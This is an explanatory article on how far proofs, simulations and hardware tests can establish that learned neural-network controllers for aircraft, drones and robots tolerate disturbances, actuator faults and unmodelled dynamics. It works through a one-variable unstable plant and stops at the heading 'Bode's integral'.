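# Learned controllers and unforeseen faults: what proofs, simulations and real-world tests can show

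## Learned controllers, faults, and what counts as an unforeseen condition

A controller is a device or program that measures what a machine is doing and acts on the machine to keep it in a desired state. Aircraft autopilots and wall thermostats are examples. Engineers have traditionally written the rule a controller follows by hand, starting from equations for the machine. A learned controller gets its rule from training, in which a computer tries many versions of the rule, usually in a simulation of the machine, and keeps the changes that improve a score. The rule is often a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell just by reading those numbers what the controller will do in a given situation.

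Such controllers can be very good under the conditions they were trained in. But an aircraft may pick up ice, lose part of a control surface or fail in a way its designers never considered. Mathematical proof, simulation and tests on the real machine each provide some evidence for trusting the controller before that happens. How much they provide depends on what "unforeseen" means, and defining that exactly takes a little control theory.

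### Feedback, stability and training

Cruise control is the first example in an introductory lecture from Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH, 2020). The driver sets a speed and the controller adjusts the throttle, but the slope of the road also affects the car's speed. Control engineers call the thing being controlled, here the car, the *plant*. The *state* of the plant is the set of quantities that matter for what it does next; for cruise control, speed is enough. An influence that the controller does not command, such as the slope, is a *disturbance*. *Open-loop* control would hold the throttle at the setting that gives 90 km/h on a flat road, so the car would slow down on the first uphill stretch. *Feedback*, or *closed-loop* control, compares the measured speed with the desired speed and adjusts the throttle according to the difference. The plant and controller then continually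 affect each other, and engineers study them together as one system, the *closed loop*.

A closed loop must first be stable. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to a textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, defines stability as bounded disturbances giving bounded errors. A hill of limited steepness may slow the car by a few kilometres an hour, but it must not make its speed error grow without limit. Feedback can also introduce instability, as when a driver corrects a skid too hard and too late.

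Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and reward, uses different terms from control engineering. Dally and van Kampen (2022), who trained a flight controller in a simulation of a small business jet, explain in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* that the controller is called the agent, the plant the environment, and the control input the action. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that both fields work with the same object, a function that gives the next state from the current state and an action. Control engineers usually write the next state as a fixed function plus a disturbance, whereas reinforcement learning researchers write a probability distribution over next states.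 An engineer who then puts a limit on the disturbance is making an assumption about the worst that can happen, while a distribution is an assumption about how often each outcome occurs.

*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) describes training in general as a repeated cycle. The designer runs a policy in a simulator or on a real machine for a fixed number of steps and records the state, action and reward at each step. The designer then alters the policy and tries again, aiming for a high total reward in few trials. One of the oldest ways to alter the policy is random search, in which the designer nudges the policy's numbers in a random direction, runs it, does the same in the opposite direction, and then moves the numbers towards whichever did better. According to Recht, neural networks only replace a simpler function and don't change the idea. The score depends only on what happened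 in the trials. If no trial included a jammed rudder, nothing in the training pushed the policy towards coping with one, and any ability to do so is a by-product.

### A plant that runs away

The smallest plant that shows the difficulties has a single number x for its state:

dx/dt = x + u + d

Here x is the distance from the desired state, which is zero, u is the controller's action, and d is a disturbance of any shape whose size never exceeds some limit D. The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes. With u and d both zero, x grows at a rate equal to itself, so that a small error doubles about every 0.7 units of time. A broomstick on an open palm falls in much the same way. Take as controller

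u = −k x

which pushes back in proportion to the error, with a strength k that engineers call the *gain*. Substitution gives dx/dt = −(k − 1)x + d. If k is below 1, the push is too weak and x still runs away. At exactly 1, x adds up the disturbances, and a steady one carries it off. Above 1 the closed loop is stable: an initial error dies away as e^(−(k−1)t), and in the long run the disturbance can hold x no further from zero than D/(k − 1). For k = 3 and D = 1 that distance is 0.5.

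Training this controller means choosing k. Suppose that every trial starts at x = 1 without disturbance, and that the trainer penalizes error and effort by x² + u² at each moment. The total penalty is then (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)), which is 2.83 for k = 4, 2.5 for k = 3, and 3.25 for k = 1.5. It is lowest at k = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. A random search that started at 4 would move down to 2.41 and stay there. A neural network could do no better in this setup. Recht notes that for a linear plant and a quadratic penalty over unlimited time, the best policy is a fixed multiple of the state, and that random noise raises the penalty without changing that multiple.

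The example uses an unstable plant because of three facts that Stein (2003) gave in *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of his 1989 lecture. Unstable plants are harder to control than stable ones, by an amount that one can calculate. Their controllers are critical to operation, since the plant runs away if the controller stops. The closed loop is only locally stable, so a large enough push puts it beyond recovery. To see this last fact in the example, suppose that the actuator, the motor or fin that carries out u, has a largest push of 2, since every real actuator has some limit. Once x has passed 2, the actuator cannot stop it from growing unless a disturbance happens to help. One of Stein's examples was the Saab Gripen, a prototype of which crashed on landing in February 1989. He held that the control system had a traceable responsibility for the crash.

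Unlike a disturbance, a fault changes the plant, its sensors or its actuators. If the actuator delivers only a fraction b of what the controller commands, the plant becomes dx/dt = x + bu + d, and the closed loop is stable only if bk exceeds 1. With k = 3, the loop stays stable when the actuator is at half strength, though the limit on the error rises from D/2 to 2D. At 30% strength, bk is 0.9 and x grows without bound, slowly at first. This fault can't be treated as a bounded disturbance, because its size would be 2.1x, which grows with x and eventually exceeds any assumed limit D.

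### What "not trained on" can mean

The mildest case is a value outside the training range. If d never exceeded 1 in the trials and reaches 2 in use, the controller faces a larger value of the same quantity, and with k = 3 the limit on the error doubles from 0.5 to 1. Small departures like this are normal in physical systems. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, list signal noise, production tolerances and recalibration among the reasons to expect them, and warn that the performance of data-based systems degrades rapidly outside experimental conditions. Experimenters have long tested for this. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes policies trained at certain values of mass and friction and then run at others. A common precaution is domain randomisation, which means training in a simulator that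 randomly varies its physical parameters.

For the example plant, one can calculate what a larger value will do. This is generally not possible for a neural network, because its output may be well behaved within the range of its training data and erratic outside it. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, addressed this partly by limiting how steeply their network's output can change with its input. They trained the network on 12 minutes of drone flight in six wind conditions, tested the controller in a wind tunnel at up to 12.1 m/s, and reported that it extrapolates to winds absent from the training data. Wind of unknown strength is a *known unknown*, because the designers expected wind but did not know how strong it would be.

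A controller faces a harder test when it meets a whole kind of disturbance that was left out of its training. *Deep reinforcement learning of airfoil pitch control in a highly disturbed environment* (2024) used two kinds, smooth and impulsive. Policies trained on one did not automatically cope with the other, and in one case a policy gave unstable results. The experimenters then trained ten more policies on a random mixture of both. These did slightly worse on each kind than policies trained only on that kind, but their worst results were considerably better than those of policies tested on the kind they had not trained on. Training on a mixture is a sensible remedy, but it adds the held-out kind to the training, so the results don't show how the policies would handle a third kind.

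In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) systematically introduced faults into a set of standard control tasks. Policies withstood disturbances to their actions better than disturbances to their observations or to the dynamics of the plant. Algorithms explicitly designed for robustness did about as well as the best of the others, so a method's label does not settle how robust it is.

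Finally, there are *unknown unknowns*, faults that nobody thought of, so they are missing from the equations, the training and the test plan. Engineers often cite metal fatigue, which brought down de Havilland Comet airliners in the 1950s, as an example. Testers cannot inject such a fault, because a simulator can only run a fault that somebody has written down, for example as a formula for d or a smaller b.

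A disturbance called "unmodelled" can still be one the testers foresaw. *Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (2026) reports 100 simulations in which a trained policy, without retraining, met an additional "unmodeled" disturbance and kept its tracking error low and bounded. The disturbance was A[sin ωt + cos ωt + 0.2 sin ωt cos ωt], with new values of the amplitude A and the frequency ω drawn for each run. This is a sine wave plus a much smaller one at twice the frequency, and it never exceeds about 1.51A. The policy may not have met this disturbance in training, but the testers had its formula. In the example plant, it would be another d with a known limit, and the bound D/(k − 1) would cover it whatever its shape.

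Dally and van Kampen's tests were more varied. They put their jet controller through six failure cases, including a rudder jammed at −15°, ailerons that had lost 70% of their effectiveness, icing, a structural failure and a backward shift of the centre of gravity. In each case the simulated aircraft stayed stable and completed a climbing turn. The range is impressive, but the testers chose every fault. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid that suffered faults in its actuators, dynamics and surroundings only after training had ended. A controller that adapted during the run did better than one that had trained with faults. Here too the experimenters picked the faults, so even those left out of training were ones they had foreseen.

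Tests on held-out kinds are therefore evidence about unknown unknowns only if the kinds somebody thought of affect the plant in much the same way as the kinds nobody thought of. This assumption has some support, because physically different causes often amount to an extra force or a weaker actuator, and a controller that copes with a wide variety of these has a fair chance of coping with the next. But testers tend to choose kinds that are easy to add to a simulator. With k = 3, the example plant passes tests with a sine wave, a steady push and random noise, all of size 1 or less, and it passes them all because of the same bound, so a thousand such tests are hardly better than one. The plant still runs away if an actuator drops to 30% strength.

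The unstable airfoil policy is enough to show that competence with one kind of gust doesn't automatically carry over to another, while no number of passed tests can establish that it always will. *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Matni, Pappas and Recht, accordingly sets out a research plan in which design before deployment handles the known unknowns and monitoring during operation is meant to find the unknown unknowns.

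### What a reliability claim has to contain

Calling a controller "robust" means little without stating what it is robust against and how often. A claim that others can check has four parts: the behaviour promised, the conditions covered, the probability of that behaviour under those conditions, and the confidence in that probability that the evidence justifies. For the example plant, a complete claim might cover runs in which x starts between −1 and 1, the disturbances come from a stated distribution of gusts, and the actuator has at least 80% of its strength. It would state, with 95% confidence, that x stays between −2 and 2 for 100 units of time in at least 99.9% of those runs.

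The 99.9% is the rate claimed for the machine, and the 95% confidence means that if the true rate were below 99.9%, a test campaign of this design would wrongly support the claim at most one time in twenty. Suppose all 100 simulations with the sine-wave disturbance had kept within an error limit fixed in advance. A controller that fails 3% of the time gets through 100 independent runs without a failure about one time in twenty, so the runs would support a failure rate below roughly 3%, at 95% confidence, for amplitudes and frequencies drawn in the same way. They would not support any figure for a disturbance of another shape. Dally and van Kampen's main claim gives a behaviour and a list of conditions, without a probability. A probability would be hard to give, since nobody knows how often a rudder jams at just that angle.

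Theorems can have the same parts. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) considers a linear plant whose parameters the designer has to estimate from N experiments, and a controller that minimises the average penalty over a range of plausible parameters. The proven behaviour is that the penalty exceeds the best possible one by no more than a bound that shrinks roughly as 1/N. The conditions are a linear plant, Gaussian noise and a large enough N. The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. This probability is over the random data from the experiments, so it serves as a confidence level, the chance that the data were good enough for the bound to hold. It does not predict how a particular run will go. If an actuator weakens after the experiments, the theorem's conditions no longer describe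 the plant, and the probability 1 − δ no longer applies.

No one can list an unknown unknown among the conditions a claim covers, because listing it requires having thought of it. A claim can cover it only through a general description, such as "whatever occurs on flights like these", and this limits the evidence that can support the claim. A theorem applies to a model. For example, a certificate is a function whose checked properties prove that a closed loop is stable or safe, but only for the equations that someone wrote down. A simulation shows what a program computes for the faults its users chose. A real-world test samples real conditions, including any present during the test that nobody had thought of.

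## Proofs that a learned controller tolerates a stated set of disturbances

The usual way to prove a limit like the example plant's D/(k − 1) is Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, which also works for plants whose equations nobody can solve. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns each state a number that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, rather like an energy. If V falls at every state the closed loop can pass through, the loop must settle. Lyapunov functions are the most common certificates for learned controllers.

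### The argument on the example plant

With a gain of k = 5 the closed loop is dx/dt = −4x + d. Take V = x²/2. Its rate of change is x times the rate of change of x:

dV/dt = −4x² + x d

The designer knows only that d never exceeds D in size, so the most d can add to the rate of change of V is |x|D. V therefore falls whenever |x| is greater than D/4. From any start, the state settles toward the range within D/4 of zero, and once inside, no allowed disturbance can push it out. At time t, |x| is at most e^(−4t)|x(0)| + D/4. The first term, the effect of the starting state, fades with time, and the second is proportional to the disturbance bound D. Control engineers call this property *input-to-state stability*.

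This derivation assumes nothing about training or the shape of d, which can even be a push that an opponent chooses at every instant while watching x. But someone has to state D beforehand, and the proof does not cover anything larger.

No fixed D covers a weakened actuator, because the shortfall grows with x, but the argument still works if the limit can grow with x too. At 80% strength the actuator falls short by 0.2 × 5|x| = |x|, so V changes at a rate of at most −3x² + |x|D and the state ends up within D/3 of zero. V still falls outside some distance from zero as long as the shortfall is below 4|x|, which means the actuator must be above 20% strength. This matches the earlier condition that bk must exceed 1.

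These proofs also need a region of starting states when the actuator has a limit, such as a largest push of 2. The command −5x reaches that limit at |x| = 0.4, and beyond that the push stays at 2. For positive x, with D = 1, the worst disturbance then makes x change at a rate of x − 2 + 1, which is negative only while x is below 1. V falls from any start with |x| below 1, and the state ends up within 0.25 of zero. From further out, some disturbances can drive the state further from zero. The set of starts from which the state provably returns is the *proved region*, also known as a certified region of attraction. Its size matters as much as the existence of the proof.

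### Certifying a neural network

When the controller is a network, V is rarely derived by hand. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained one network as the controller together with another as V. They started both from the best controller for a linear approximation of the plant, then penalised the pair at sampled states where V was not positive or did not fall fast enough under the worst allowed disturbance. A formula, the counterpart of replacing x d by |x|D, gives that disturbance, so training did not have to search for it.

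Meeting the conditions at every sampled state does not prove that a controller meets them at the states in between, so trainers search for violations. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) looked for states where V rises by following the slope of the violation uphill, then retrained on them. They report that this repairs a pair of networks that nearly works but tends to fail on a poor one. They therefore add a preliminary stage that enlarges the training box step by step and draws samples from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the final region filled less than 1% of the box, so almost all random samples would have missed it.

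A program produces the proof by bounding a formula over a whole box of states at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one widely used program works. The program treats the plant's equations, the controller and V as one long chain of simple operations. For each nonlinear operation, it finds two straight lines that enclose its output over the box, one above and one below. Chaining these lines together gives guaranteed limits on the change in V. If the upper limit is negative, V falls at every state in the box, and the box passes.

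The bounds are loose, so a box can fail the check even though the condition holds throughout it. The remedy is to split the box. For the example plant with D = 1 and no actuator limit, suppose the box is x from 0.4 to 1 and the program bounds −4x² and x d separately.

| Box | Highest −4x² | Highest x d | Limit on dV/dt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1 | −0.64 | 1 | 0.36 | split |
| 0.7 to 1 | −1.96 | 1 | −0.96 | pass |
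| 0.4 to 0.7 | −0.64 | 0.7 | 0.06 | split |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | −0.64 | 0.55 | −0.09 | pass |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | −1.21 | 0.7 | −0.51 | pass |

Checking three smaller boxes answers the question that checking the large box left open. Below 0.25, no amount of splitting would help, because the disturbance can make V rise there. The check therefore has to leave out a small ball around the desired state, and the proof then shows that the system reaches the neighbourhood of that ball.

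The program must also ensure that the state cannot leave the box it has checked. The standard method is to report only the states where V is below some level ρ, chosen so that the next state still lies in the box. In the discrete-time version in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, V loses at least a fraction κ of its value at each step and gains at most ν from the disturbance. If V starts below ρ and ν is at most κρ, V never rises above ρ.

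The program ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A timeout does not mean that the controller is bad. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) made timeouts rarer by training on boxes of states instead of single states, which produced networks that are easy to bound. On its hardest problem, the check took 0.8 hours, against 8.9 hours for the best earlier method, and the proved region was 164 times larger. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds the network for V so that it is positive whatever its weights are, which leaves one fewer condition to check.

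### Reachable sets and converging paths

Another kind of proof uses the *reachable set* instead of V. It computes, one time step at a time, a set containing every state the plant can reach from a given set of starts under any allowed disturbance. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call the system safe if it reaches a goal set from every start within a fixed number of steps and no reachable state is in a forbidden set. This kind of proof suits a task with an end, such as a landing. It doesn't cover the time after the last step, whereas a Lyapunov proof holds for as long as its assumptions do.

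Computed reachable sets tend to grow too large. In time steps of 0.1, the example plant moves from x to x + 0.1(x + u + d). With u = −5x this is 0.6x + 0.1d, so starts between −1 and 1 lead to states within 0.7 of zero after one step and 0.52 after two. A program that bounds x and u separately ignores that u opposes x. It adds 1.1 from x, 0.5 from u and 0.1 from d, and gets a bound of 1.7 after one step and 2.82 after two, although the range of real states shrinks. The method of Akinwande and colleagues bounds plant and network as a single chain over all the steps, which preserves such cancellations.

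*Contraction theory* concerns the distance between two paths of the same plant. Two copies of the example plant under the same disturbance approach each other as e^(−4t), wherever they start, so the theory suits controllers that have to follow a moving target. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) uses it to treat the error of a learned controller as one more disturbance. The long-run limit on the distance from the target path then increases linearly with the learning error. If a network reproduces −5x to within 0.2 everywhere, the example plant with D = 1 ends up within 1.2/4 = 0.3 of zero. The theorem requires the largest error in the region, but training measures the error at samples, often as an average.

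The tutorial by Li and colleagues expresses contraction as a condition that the same program can check. The condition compares each state with its neighbours, which doubles the number of variables.

### How large a system anyone has certified

Doubling the number of variables greatly increases the computation. Cutting every axis into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two state variables and 100 million for eight. Programs use more efficient ways of splitting, but the number of boxes still grows steeply. Shi and colleagues needed about 154 million boxes for a drone with six state variables that moves only in a vertical plane. When its controller had to work from an estimate of the state, the estimation errors became variables too. This version had eight variables and took 2.7 billion boxes.

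| System | Variables | Time to check that V falls | Proved region | Largest disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, Wei and colleagues | 4 | 13 s | 5.4% of a box reaching 0.4 to 1.4 each way | friction, coefficient 0.001 |
| Planar drone, Wei and colleagues | 6 | 8.4 min | inside a box reaching 0.3 to 1.4 each way | sideways acceleration 0.003 |
| Four-joint robot arm, Wei and colleagues | 8 | 9.5 h | inside a box reaching 0.5 to 1.4 each way | vertical force 0.025 N |
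| Planar drone, Shi and colleagues | 6 | 49 s | volume 54.4, about 1% of the box | none |
| Planar drone with estimated state, Shi and colleagues | 8 | 0.8 h | volume 0.0000011, about 0.1% of the box | none |

Wei and colleagues used small networks for the drone and the arm, with one hidden layer of 32 units in the controller and one of 128 units in V. They ran all their checks on one desktop computer with a single graphics card. In their results, each extra pair of state variables multiplied the checking time by roughly 40 to 70. The comparison is rough because the controlled systems differ, but at that rate, checking a drone that moves in three dimensions, with twelve state variables, would take the same computer roughly two to five years. Wei and colleagues call scaling to very high dimensions a fundamental challenge.

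The disturbances are also small. A sideways acceleration of 0.003 metres per second squared is about 0.03% of gravity, far less than an ordinary breeze causes in a small drone. The arm's 0.025 newtons is the weight of about two and a half grams. The experimenters set these limits, and the controllers may well withstand more, but the proof covers every disturbance shape only up to these sizes.

Progress has still been quick. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported certified regions 5 to 150,000 times larger by volume than earlier methods gave, and checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, an older general-purpose solver, on the systems they could formally verify. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) proved limits on how strongly a plant responds to disturbances and uncertainty. Their limits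 held over regions up to 78 times larger than those from a method based on matrix inequalities. A factor that large partly reflects how tiny some of the earlier regions were.

All of this evidence is numerical, and no physical arm or drone ran the controllers in the table. After the proof for the arm, Wei and colleagues simulated 200 runs from the edge of the proved region, using the same equations as the proof.

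### Theorems about faults

A proof that covers disturbances up to a stated limit can also cover a modest loss of actuator strength, as the example plant showed. Larger faults need separate theorems. In a set of lecture slides, Melkior Ornik, an engineer at the University of Illinois, distinguishes between weakened actuators, partial loss of control and changed dynamics, such as those of a damaged aircraft. For each, he looks for a conservative estimate of what the plant can still do.

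Partial loss of control means that an actuator keeps acting but no longer responds to commands. If the example plant has two actuators, A with a largest push of 2 and B with a largest push of 1, together they can bring x back to zero from anywhere below 3. If B goes dead, A alone can do so from anywhere below 2. If B instead pushes at random or against A, A may have to use up to 1 of its strength to cancel B, and return is certain only from below 1. From x = 0.5, the healthy plant can reach zero in 0.18 units of time, but it may need 0.69 if B pushes against A. If B were as strong as A, return to zero could not be guaranteed from any starting point above it.

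This calculation uses only B's strength, so it covers every cause of the trouble with B, from a broken gear to a hacker. It assumes that somebody knows which actuator has been lost, that the rest of the plant is unchanged, and that A reacts at once. Later work that Ornik lists allows for a delayed reaction, and the result then depends on the length of the delay as well as the strength of the lost actuator.

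For changed dynamics, the method considers every set of equations consistent with what is still known, such as physical laws and the motion observed so far. It counts a state as reachable only if the plant could get there under all of them. Suppose damage has replaced the x in the example equation with an unknown function g(x), and we know only that g is zero at zero and changes by at most L per unit of x. Starting from zero with a push of up to 2, the plant can certainly reach any state less than 2/L from zero, a distance of 2 if L = 1 and 1 if L = 2. This holds even for a fault that nobody foresaw, provided g stays within the limit set by L.

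These theorems concern what some sequence of actions could achieve, but the learned controller may not find that sequence. It does on the example plant, where A running u = −5x up to its limit recovers from everywhere below 1, which is the best possible. In an aircraft with a dozen control surfaces, the right response to a jammed one may be an unusual combination of movements of the others, which training on healthy aircraft does not require a policy to learn.

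### What one theorem assumes

The theorem behind Wei and colleagues' robot-arm result is typical and has only a few conditions. If they hold, the state never leaves the proved region, and after a finite time it stays within a fixed distance of zero.

| Assumption | In the example plant | Can tests on the real machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model: dx/dt = f(x, u) + G d, where f is known and smooth and G gives the directions in which d acts | x + u + d | In part, at the states and actions tried |
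| Disturbance: the size of d never exceeds a known limit, which may vary with the state | D = 1 | Tests can refute the limit but not confirm it for all future use |
| Measurement: the controller receives the whole state, exactly and at once | x is known at every instant | Largely, against a better instrument |
| Actuator: the plant receives the action that the controller computes, within known limits | −5x, up to a push of 2 | Yes, for the condition of the actuator on that day |
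| Start: the state begins inside the proved region | \|x\| below 1 | Yes, at every start, if the sensors are good |
| Certificate: V is positive away from zero and falls by a set minimum rate everywhere in the region outside a small ball | V = x²/2, with a ball slightly wider than 0.25 | No test needed, since a computer checks it from the equations |

Only the certificate is checked exhaustively. An operator can confirm the starting state each time. The other assumptions concern a physical object, and a test can detect that they are false at the time of the test.

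These proofs depend most on the model of the machine. Wei and colleagues state that their method does not certify an unknown plant. It can tolerate a wrong model if somebody supplies a proven limit on the error throughout the region, and the guarantee is then "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself". One test problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a planar drone with a small network trained to imitate them, so that the verifying programs have only simple operations to handle. A pass is a sound proof about that network, and applying it to a real drone would require a limit on the difference between the two. The model must also include everything that matters to the control loop, because an omitted effect, such as an actuator lagging behind its commands, can make a certified loop unstable.

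## Model errors that a proof leaves out

Whether an omitted lag makes a loop unstable depends largely on the gain. For the example plant, training earlier chose the gain by penalising x² + u². A designer who cares more about error than about effort would put a weight r below 1 on the effort and penalise x² + r u². From a start at x = 1, the total penalty is then (1 + r k²)/(2(k − 1)), which is lowest at

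k = 1 + √(1 + 1/r)

A weight of 1/15 gives k = 5, the gain in the Lyapunov proof, and a weight of 1/360 gives k = 20. In the model, k = 20 is the better gain, because the same proof works and the disturbance can hold x at most D/19 from zero, instead of D/4.

### Two short lags

That calculation assumes that the push u equals the command −kx at every instant. A real actuator needs time to move. Let the unit of time be one second, and suppose that the command passes through two stages, say a motor and the fin it turns:

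0.1 dv/dt = −kx − v

0.1 du/dt = v − u

Each stage makes up about 63% of a sudden change in its input within 0.1 seconds. To find out whether the loop settles, look for motions of the form e^(st) that satisfy these two equations together with dx/dt = x + u. They exist only if

s³ + 19s² + 80s + 100(k − 1) = 0

The loop is stable if e^(st) dies away for all three solutions s. A test by the mathematician Edward Routh checks this without solving the equation. All the coefficients must be positive, which requires k to be above 1, and 19 × 80 must exceed 100(k − 1), which requires k to be below 16.2. The loop is therefore stable with a gain of 5 but unstable with a gain of 20. With k = 20, x swings back and forth about every 0.64 seconds, and the swing doubles about every 1.7 seconds until the actuator reaches its limit. The swing grows because the push arrives late and is still driving x in one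 direction after x has crossed zero.

The proof for k = 20 is a correct deduction from dx/dt = x + u + d, but the real plant does not follow that equation. A simulator built on the same equation gives the same result, however many runs and disturbances the tester tries, so the simulations are not independent evidence. Randomly varying the actuator's strength by up to 40% does not reveal the problem either. The effective gain then lies between 12 and 28, and without the lags, which the equation omits, every gain above 1 is stable.

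With k = 5, the system stays stable despite the lags, but the proved error limit no longer holds. A steady push of size D still holds x at D/4, but a sinusoidal push of the same size, repeating every 1.4 seconds, makes x swing as far as 0.45D. Actuator lags are one kind of *unmodelled dynamics*. Others include structural bending, sensor delay and computer response time. Rohrs's counterexample, the best-known case against adaptive controllers, depends on a similar omission.

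### Margins

Since every model omits something, engineers ask how much error a loop can take. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the strength of the loop can change before it becomes unstable. A delay shifts a sine wave by part of its cycle, measured in degrees, with 360° in a full cycle. The *phase margin* is the shift that makes the loop unstable, taken at the frequency at which a signal returns around the loop at its original size. The *delay margin* expresses that shift in seconds.

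| Gain k | Proved error limit, no lags | Phase margin, no lags | Delay margin, no lags | Room to raise the gain, with lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | D/4 | 78° | 0.28 s | 3.2 times |
| 12 | D/11 | 85° | 0.12 s | 1.35 times |
| 20 | D/19 | 87° | 0.08 s | none, already unstable |

As the gain rises, the phase margin improves but the delay margin gets worse, because the loop acts on faster motions and a given delay takes up a larger part of a faster cycle. An engineer who looked only at the phase margin would have picked k = 20.

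An optimal controller that measures the whole state exactly always has a good margin in the model. In the example, the formula for k gives more than 2 for every weight r, so the actuator can lose half its strength. In general, the loop stays stable if the gain falls by half or rises by any amount, and its phase margin is at least 60°. Lavretsky and Krstic (2026), in *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems*, used this kind of controller in a simulated F-16 to damp a side-to-side rocking that delta-wing aircraft develop at low speed. When they added actuators to the loop and made the roll control fast enough to act on motions of 22 radians per second (about 3.5 cycles a second), the phase margin fell to 45°. At that speed the loop also reached frequencies at which the airframe bends. They recommend 4 to 6 radians per second, which is well below the speed at which either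 problem appeared.

### Optimal controllers that work from noisy measurements

The 60° guarantee no longer holds when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. The entire abstract of *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) is "There are none." LQG stands for linear quadratic Gaussian, which refers to a linear plant, a quadratic penalty and Gaussian noise. The optimal controller for this problem combines an estimator, which runs a copy of the plant's equations and corrects it with each measurement, and a fixed gain, which multiplies the estimate.

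Doyle's example has two state variables, each of which grows by itself as x does in the example plant. The controller measures only one of them. Suppose that the real actuator is m times as strong as the estimator's equations assume. Doyle showed that the loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/[(2 + √(4 + q))(2 + √(4 + σ))]

where q is the weight on error in the penalty and σ is the strength of the random disturbance. With both equal to 1, an actuator 6% too strong makes the loop unstable. With both equal to 1,000, an excess of 0.09% is enough. Larger values shrink the margin towards zero, so no guarantee holds for all such designs. Doyle pointed out that control engineers had often treated both changes, a lighter penalty on control effort and a noisier model, as ways to improve a design. He added that stable plants can give equally small margins, and that designers therefore have to test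 the margins of each design.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a trained policy has the same weakness. They discretized Doyle's plant with a 0.1-second time step and set q and σ to 1,000. The optimal controller had a phase margin of 0.070° and gain margins of 0.9802 and 1.0007, so an actuator 2% too weak or 0.07% too strong would make the loop unstable.

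The policy was a formula with four adjustable numbers and a small memory, improved by gradient steps from 30,000 random starting points. Training used the exact expected reward, which corresponds to unlimited data, so a shortage of trials cannot explain the result. The best policy scored 8.3% worse than the optimum. Its gain margins were 0.9633 and 1.0109, and its phase margin was 0.331°. These are slightly better than the optimal controller's, but an actuator only 1.1% too strong would still make the system unstable. Training that came closer to the optimum would also have brought the margins closer to the optimal controller's.

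In a second test, policies with similar costs differed widely in robustness. Venkataraman and Seiler trained 25 policies on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. The policies' costs ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0085, against an optimum of 0.0072, but the least robust policy tolerated changes in gain of about 1.3% and the most robust about 31%. A designer could not have identified the more robust policies by ranking them by cost.

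Their remedy was to multiply the policy's command during training by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b, with b as high as 0.4. Increasing b widened the margins on both plants but worsened performance. They had only numerical results on two small plants and left the theory to later work. They also considered the more obvious remedy, training under stronger random disturbances, but this made the margins on Doyle's plant smaller, because the effect of a wrong actuator strength, unlike that of a disturbance, grows with the controller's own commands. A designer who trains a drone in ever stronger simulated gusts may therefore get a policy that tolerates less wear in its motors. The random factor protects only against the kind of error it imitates, so for the example plant with k = 20, training would have to vary the delay.

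### Measuring the margins of learned controllers

Testers can measure the margin of a neural network by provoking failure. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) does this for an autopilot. It defines the gain margin as the largest increase in gain that leaves the loop stable, and the phase margin as the largest time delay that does so, and finds both numerically. A search like this in a simulator misses the effects of anything the simulator omits. For the example plant with k = 20 and no lags, it would find no upper limit on the gain.

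Tests on the real machine include the actuator's lags. In *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) describe a test that needs no model. The experimenter places the machine near its target state, multiplies the controller's output by a chosen factor or delays its measurements by a chosen time, and watches whether the machine stays under control. They trained controllers for both performance and margin on a Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, and report that these did better than controllers trained for performance alone, including when all the training took place on hardware. Each experiment lasts a finite time and tries one delay, and the result holds only near the target state and for the machine in its present condition.

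A margin can also be built into the training. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) presents a method that alternates between raising the reward and moving the network to a nearby one with a proven margin. It uses the *disk margin*, which covers simultaneous errors of strength and timing, because a loop with large separate gain and phase margins can still fail under a tiny combination of the two. A suitably centred disk of size 2/3 covers every constant actuator strength from half to double the design value. The proof also covers errors that vary over time, as long as they stay within the stated size. The theorem therefore applies to more machines, but the designer still has to choose a size that covers the real machine's errors.

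### Bode's integral

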